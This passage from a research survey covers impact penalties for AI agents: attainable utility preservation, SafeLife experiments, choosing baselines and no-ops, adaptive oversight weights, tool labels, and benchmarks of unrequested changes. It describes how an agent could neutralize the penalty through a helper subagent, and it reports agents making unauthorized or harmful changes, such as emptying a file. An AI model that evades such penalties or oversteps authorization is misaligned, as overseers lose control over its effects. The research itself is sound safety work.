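This works only if the agent gives up control of the helper and the helper stays off the button. If the helper would obey an order to go south, the agent could have the button pressed by giving that order, so its auxiliary value would rise to $\gamma$. If the helper were going to press the button anyway, the agent could earn the auxiliary reward by waiting, so its auxiliary value would rise as the helper approached. When both requirements are met, the penalty no longer limits what the agent and helper could do together, though it still limits what they actually do.

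A penalty for losses is harder for the agent to avoid. Suppose the agent is 15 turns from the red button and has to give its legs to the helper. It can no longer reach the button, so its auxiliary value falls from $\gamma^{15}$ to 0 unless the helper follows its orders. An independent helper could press the button itself, but the button works only once, so the auxiliary value would be 0 afterwards.

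Attainable utility preservation penalizes both losses and gains, so the agent has to keep $V$ close to the baseline. Armstrong compares the agent to someone who must carry little cash but still be able to get more, and so carries a bank card. The table gives his conclusions on whether a subagent neutralizes the penalty.

| What the measure penalizes | Stepwise inaction baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
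|---|---|---|
| Changes in facts about the world (twenty billion questions) | Yes | No |
| Losses of the agent's abilities (relative reachability) | Yes | No |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Yes | Mostly |
| Both losses and gains (attainable utility) | Yes | Mostly |

The column for the stepwise baseline is too pessimistic if the designer adds inaction rollouts, which bring the comparison close to the one in the other column. The verdict on attainable utility matters most, because Turner and colleagues penalized gains specifically to stop agents from acquiring power. It is also the least certain, because Armstrong worked out his examples by hand with one auxiliary reward, and a larger set of rewards would impose many more conditions on the helper. He replies that an intelligent helper could satisfy more conditions than he can, and that the penalty only has to be lower than for the alternatives.

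To include the helper's abilities in the penalty, the designer would first have to define a helper. Armstrong imagines a boulder rolling past the red button. Physics determines its path, just as a program determines a simple robot's. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south, and there is no obvious point at which the question starts to make sense for a machine.

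Some later proposals deal with helpers more directly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) concerns corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. For helpers, it starts from a reward function that penalizes creating agents that aren't corrigible, and requires the same of any agents that those agents create. This targets the right behaviour, but the reward function has to recognize such agents, which Armstrong thinks may be impossible.

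*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) puts five objectives in strict order of priority: deference, access to the off switch, truthfulness, an impact penalty that extends attainable utility preservation, and the task. Its guarantee covers agents that create other agents, but does not depend on the impact penalty alone.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the action values in attainable utility preservation with arbitrary scoring functions. By Armstrong's diagnosis, a score that does not optimize over the agent's own actions would remove the agent's reason to block those actions. This change alone would not close the loophole for helpers if doing nothing still guaranteed a penalty of 0.

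The same loophole appears in a proposal for insuring AI agents. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging for each action according to how much riskier it is than a safe default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. The contract fixes the default in advance, so the operator cannot pick one that makes the action look harmless. Chen proves that the underlying risk measure is time-consistent, meaning that if one loss is never riskier than another at a later time, it is not riskier now. This differs from having no incentive to restrict oneself. Chen also proves that, under certain assumptions, splitting an action into smaller ones does not lower the total charge within one account.

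Chen acknowledges that neither result stops an agent from acting through proxy agents. The suggested remedy is a contract that counts everything under common control together. That would cover a helper that takes orders, but perhaps not Armstrong's helper in the short corridor, because the agent can use that helper to evade the penalty only by giving up control of it.

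## Computing the comparison outside small simulated worlds

Most experiments so far have used worlds small enough for a program to list every state. In a larger world, a designer may have to settle for a worse penalty that a computer can calculate. The table lists what the main formulations need to find the baseline and to measure the deviation from it.

| Formulation | To find the baseline | To measure the deviation |
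|---|---|---|
| One-step AUP | Only the chance to try the no-op | Auxiliary value functions |
| AUP with inaction rollouts | A no-op model (the published planning agents had a full model) | Auxiliary value functions |
| Stepwise relative reachability | A no-op model | Reachability between all pairs of states |
| Start-of-episode baseline with a clock, deterministic world | A clock and one recorded episode of no-ops | Depends on the measure |
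| Paired state or reward machine | A no-op model | Depends on the measure |
| Future tasks | A no-op model, which the agent can learn | Distance from each state to each sampled goal |
| Sampled baseline state | States from a no-op rollout | Depends on the measure |
| One comparison at a random time | A clock and a no-op rollout, plus a full model if the penalty comes before the agent acts | Depends on the measure |
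| Start-of-episode baseline with shared noise | A resettable simulator that matches random events | Depends on the measure |

Computing reachability between all pairs of states is the most computationally demanding part. A world with a billion states has $10^{18}$ pairs, and the exact future-task agents ran out of memory even in a Sokoban level with three boxes. The start-of-episode baselines can be less demanding, but they need either a world that repeats itself exactly or a model of how it changes without the agent. One-step AUP needs neither, so it is the natural candidate for a larger world.

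### Attainable utility in SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tried one-step AUP in SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley's environment based on the Game of Life. SafeLife levels have billions of possible states. The agent can move, create or destroy a neighbouring cell, or do nothing. No cell is born or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disturb a moving pattern just by walking up to it.

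In three of the four tasks, the agent earned reward for keeping grey cells alive in blue areas. These were append-still-easy, append-still (which has more green cells) and append-spawn (which has spawners that create yellow cells at random). In the fourth, prune-still-easy, it earned reward for removing red cells. None of the rewards depended on green cells, so the side-effect score measured effects on them. The score was again an earth mover's distance, between the final green cells and those on a board that had run for equally long without the agent. The test therefore used the initial inaction baseline, although the agent trained on a stepwise penalty. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

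The 2019 gridworld study had used random rewards over everything the agent could observe. An agent would need far too much experience to learn the action values of such rewards in SafeLife, so Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary reward in another way:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them, trains on the recorded screens and learns to reduce each one to a single number. This number is the auxiliary reward.
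2. For the next million steps, an agent trains with PPO to collect this reward, and a network learns its action values $Q_1$.
3. With $Q_1$ now fixed, a new PPO agent trains for 3.9 million steps on the reward

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\big|Q_1(s,a) - Q_1(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

During the last stage, $\lambda$ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1, so the agent can learn the task first and reduce its side effects later. If $\lambda$ were large from the start, the agent would learn to do nothing.

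Four other agents served as comparisons. Two had no penalty, one using PPO and the other DQN. A third replaced the encoder with a random projection, a random weighted sum over a shrunken screen. The fourth, called Naive, was penalized for every cell that differed from the starting state. Each agent trained on sets of eight levels, usually with four sets per task and five runs per set.

| Task | AUP's side effects relative to plain PPO | AUP's reward | Naive penalty |
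|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 28% | Above PPO's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | About 75% | Similar to PPO's | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | Below PPO's | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Usually no reward at all |

The Naive agent did well on side effects in the three tasks where nothing moves by itself, because its starting-state baseline matched the one in the hidden score. In append-spawn, the board changes whatever the agent does, and the Naive agent wandered erratically. AUP's advantage is clearest in this task, where the choice of baseline matters.

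The random projection made little difference in prune-still-easy, but in append-spawn it reduced side effects by 48% compared with PPO while earning as much reward as AUP. (The paper also states that the projection did extremely poorly on append-spawn, but its discussion section contradicts this.) Apparently, even a nearly meaningless auxiliary reward can sometimes reduce side effects.

These results need some caution because the agents were tested on the same levels they trained on, and the results varied a good deal with the set of levels. In a separate comparison of settings on append-still-easy, the default version of AUP caused just over half the side effects that PPO did, rather than 28%. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training levels. Still, every version of AUP in the comparison of level counts and encoder sizes beat PPO, even when each episode used a new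 level. AUP needed modestly more compute, at 8 GPU-hours per run against 6 for PPO.

### What the approximations removed

With only one auxiliary reward, the penalty covers fewer kinds of side effect than the original. A change goes unpenalized if it leaves the encoder's output as easy to raise as before, even if it does other damage. The encoder also receives only a downscaled grayscale image of the screen, which loses most of the difference between a green cell and a grey one.

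Network estimates replace the optimal action values, so the convergence proof no longer applies. In situations that the auxiliary agent rarely met, the penalty is largely a guess. Keeping the estimates fixed helps, because $\lambda$ is then the only part of the reward that changes while the agent learns the task. The SafeLife version also drops the scaling term, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one encoder may not suit another. It has no inaction rollouts either, although a small disturbance in SafeLife can take many steps to spread.

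Versions with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than the version with one, even though more rewards should restore some of the breadth. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern lowers the attainable value of most rewards at once, which would explain why one is enough but not why adding more made performance worse. They also suggest the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task, since AUP learned faster than PPO once its main training began. If so, part of the result may have little to do with preserving options.

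Turner included the 2020 SafeLife study in his 2022 thesis, then developed the theory of an agent that learns its objective late rather than testing a larger world. Later experiments by Griffin and colleagues and by Tong and colleagues again used small worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) still describes impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, mainly because they require the agent to observe the state. SafeLife is more complex than such gridworlds, but Turner and colleagues had not tested AUP where part of the state is hidden. Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take on its own, and extend the limit only when slightly shorter sequences have proved safe. This requires neither a baseline nor observing the state, though it restricts long harmless tasks as much as long dangerous ones.

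### What counts as doing nothing

A gridworld's programmer includes a no-op in the list of actions, but in other settings someone has to decide what counts as doing nothing. For a car on a winding road, it could mean letting go of the wheel, holding the wheel at its current angle, or taking a foot off the pedal. The car would leave the road at a different point in each case, so the penalty for steering around the same bend can depend on which definition is used.

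Suppose a software agent is halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another. Doing nothing could mean issuing no more commands, halting the copying already under way, or restoring the old database. The first option is closest to a gridworld no-op. Under the stepwise baseline, however, the agent's actions are then compared with leaving the records half-moved, so it is penalized for finishing the job but not for abandoning it.

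The comparison can start earlier, when the car was still parked and the records were all in the old database. This works if there is an obvious starting point. Lindner and colleagues point out that it fails if the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving. An assistant that works for a company for years has no obvious starting point either.

Another option is a weaker default policy, such as one that keeps the car in its lane. Lindner and colleagues reply that experts can sometimes design a safe default, but that the work is slow and not always feasible. They consider this an open problem that researchers must solve before using these penalties for continuous control. The database is an easier case than most jobs, which have no agreed stopping points. Engineers already build such systems with safe stopping points, so the default could be to continue to the next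 one.

A designer could also compare the agent's behaviour with what people expected it to do. People expect a driver to follow the road, so steering would incur no penalty. But the expected world also never happened, so computing it takes a model of the world and a model of people's expectations. Those expectations can be hard to elicit and may not be definite. For example, someone surprised by a colleague's behaviour may also feel that it was predictable from past behaviour. Expectations seem to explain why some events strike people as important, but it is much less clear how to put them into a reward function.

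Even with a clear no-op, the comparison can fail in a world that is very sensitive to small changes. If moving an arm alters next month's weather, almost every action leads far from the baseline. Lindner and colleagues argue that the agent will then do nothing unless $\lambda$ is small, and that a small $\lambda$ may not prevent real harm. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts better, because it foresees more of these differences. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a designer who lowers $\lambda$ in fixed steps may go straight from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does damage.

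### Setting the weight while the agent works

Language models do not reliably avoid side effects even in a gridworld. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, described the Box world in text to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Pushing the box into the corner earned a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of 35, while the detour earned 43 on both. Without safety feedback, both models mostly pushed the box into the corner. When they received a warning after each dangerous step and could write rules for themselves between rounds, they took the detour by the end of a typical run. This method needs no baseline, but it needs an overseer who already knows which pushes are dangerous. When at least a tenth of the safe steps also triggered warnings, Claude's hidden score fell back to 35.

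In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati keep the shape of AUP but replace the action values with scores from any source, including other language models. For each candidate action $a$, the main agent gives a utility $U(s,a)$, and overseers give scores $q_1,\dots,q_N$. The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a baseline action $a_0$:

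$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The system takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t \Delta(s,a)$. It then observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and $\eta$ is a step size. The weight $\lambda$ rises after harm and falls after harmless actions, so the designer chooses an acceptable rate of harm instead of choosing $\lambda$.

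Suppose that the baseline action never causes a loss, that every other candidate has a positive penalty, and that there are finitely many states and actions. Above some weight $\bar\lambda$, the system then always chooses the baseline. If $\lambda_0$ is at most $\bar\lambda + \eta$, the average loss over the first $T$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

The bound holds for any sequence of states, even one that an adversary chooses, but it can be loose at first. With $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the second term is still 0.11 after 100 steps. The condition on the penalty also matters, because if every overseer gives a harmful action the same score as the baseline, the action's penalty is 0 and no weight can rule it out.

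Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each action for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. These games lack a no-op (an action that does nothing), so the baseline was whichever available action involved the fewest ethical violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

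| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In the first game, the 15% target removed about two fifths of the violations without reducing the reward. In the second, the same target reduced the reward by about a fifth.

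The close match to the targets is weaker evidence that the overseers work well than it looks. By the update rule, the average loss equals $\alpha$ plus the total change in $\lambda$ divided by $\eta T$. As long as $\lambda$ stays within limits, the average loss must approach the target whether or not the scores are informative. The quality of the overseers shows in how much reward is left. The baseline, which is the action with the fewest violations, is also a convenient choice. Finding it requires counting the violations for every action, and a system that can do this could simply refuse the bad ones.

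A target rate also permits harm up to that rate. In a gridworld with seasons, Overman and Bayati compared their adaptive method with AUP at a fixed weight. On a sample route in summer, when animals were plentiful, the adaptive agent did less harm (61 against 88). In winter it did more (55 against 33), because it had become less cautious and moved around more.

This method selects among candidate actions at deployment and trains no policy, so it does not need a Bellman equation or the Markov property. It also does not plan ahead to avoid later penalties, and it misses delayed effects unless an overseer's score anticipates them. Overman and Bayati add that the loss may be hard to observe promptly in practice, and that controlling an average rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

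### Labelling tools by their effects

For agents that work through software tools, a programmer can declare in advance what each tool does, which is a simpler source of information. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four labels. Pure tools only compute, read tools retrieve data, write tools make changes that someone can correct later, and destructive tools do something irreversible. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipient may already have read it. Each tool also has a declaration of which records it reads and writes, and whether repeating a call changes anything.

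These declarations let a program check an agent's work without a human judge. The program replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the office and marks the task as failed if anything outside the goal has changed, or if the agent took a destructive step without asking the user. Only the agent changes anything in this office, so the starting state is an adequate baseline.

Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B changed unrelated records in 10% of 498 office tasks and made 94 destructive calls without confirmation. After fine-tuning on correct examples, it made no unconfirmed destructive calls, and its success rate rose from 53% to 99%. This caution transferred badly to an online shop with tools the model had never seen. There, the version trained on cleaned data succeeded more often than the original model (83% against 74%) but made 24 unconfirmed destructive calls, compared with the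 original's 7.

The model had not seen the labels, so it had probably learned to ask when it saw particular tool names. Showing it the labels, and varying the names during training, reduced the 24 calls only to 19. Kovalenko and Redchych think the training data needs to show destructive tools under many more names. A label is also a crude deviation measure, since deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer's account would both count as destructive.

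### Testing for unrequested changes

Most recent tests of side effects in agents don't use a simulated baseline world. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) compares the changes an agent made with a list of the changes the user had authorized. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. For example, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer about an outage, and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about it. The authorized list makes the no-op unnecessary, but someone has to write it for every task, much as designers once had to list every accident. The test also doesn't measure how much harm the agent did.

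Across eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 15.2% of runs contained an unauthorized change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although their success rates differed by only five percentage points. Many of the failures came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked which of two emails the user meant. Agents acted without asking in 38.8% of these cases. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorized change. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) also scores agents by the effects of their calls in conversations with several turns.

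*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 coding tasks, each with a test for one particular harm. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another, without adding them twice if it runs again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the source file. The agents tested, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing the harm tested for, and they may have caused others. These figures do not show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker model had already caused it.

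A comparison with a no-op rollout may be feasible for such tasks. Coding agents often work in a container, a sealed-off software environment. A designer could copy the container before the agent starts, let the copy run without the agent, and compare the two afterwards. The comparison would reveal the emptied file without a special test, but it would also pick up every new log entry and temporary file, so the designer would need a deviation measure that ignores them. It would not reveal effects outside the container, such as an email the agent sent.
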